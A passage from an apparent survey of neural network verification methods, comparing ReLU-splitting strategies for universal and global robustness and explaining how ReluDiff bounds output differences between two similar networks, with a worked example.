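An earlier verifier, RABBit, applies branch and bound to universal perturbations by splitting individual ReLUs. Fukuda and colleagues use a tiny network to compare splitting on one ReLU with splitting on the corresponding difference. The first bounds the output difference to [-0.15, 0.15], and the second to [-0.067, 0.15]. They also tested 817 problems, including collision avoidance, digits and traffic signs, and report that SABRE solved more of them than the baselines and took less time. These tests concern global robustness, so they don't establish which kind of split is better for universal perturbations.

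### Comparing two networks

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) applies a similar idea to two networks with the same layout but slightly different weights. Suppose corresponding neurons compute w·y in the first network and w'·y' in the second. Their difference is

w·y - w'·y' = w·(y - y') + (w - w')·y'.

The first term carries forward the difference from the previous layer, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. If the networks are similar, both terms can stay small even when the neurons themselves have wide ranges.

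For example, let the first network compute ReLU(x) and the second ReLU(0.99·x), with x between -1 and 1. Bounding each output separately gives [0, 1] and [0, 0.99], which allow differences from -0.99 to 1. But the inputs to the two ReLUs differ by 0.01·x, so their outputs differ by at most 0.01.

An ordinary verifier can also check whether two networks are equivalent if they are combined into one that subtracts their outputs. Paulsen and colleagues used such a combined network to compare ReluDiff with DeepPoly and ReluVal, another verifier for single networks. Banerjee and Singh say RACoon could be extended to check the equivalence of two networks, but they have not done so.
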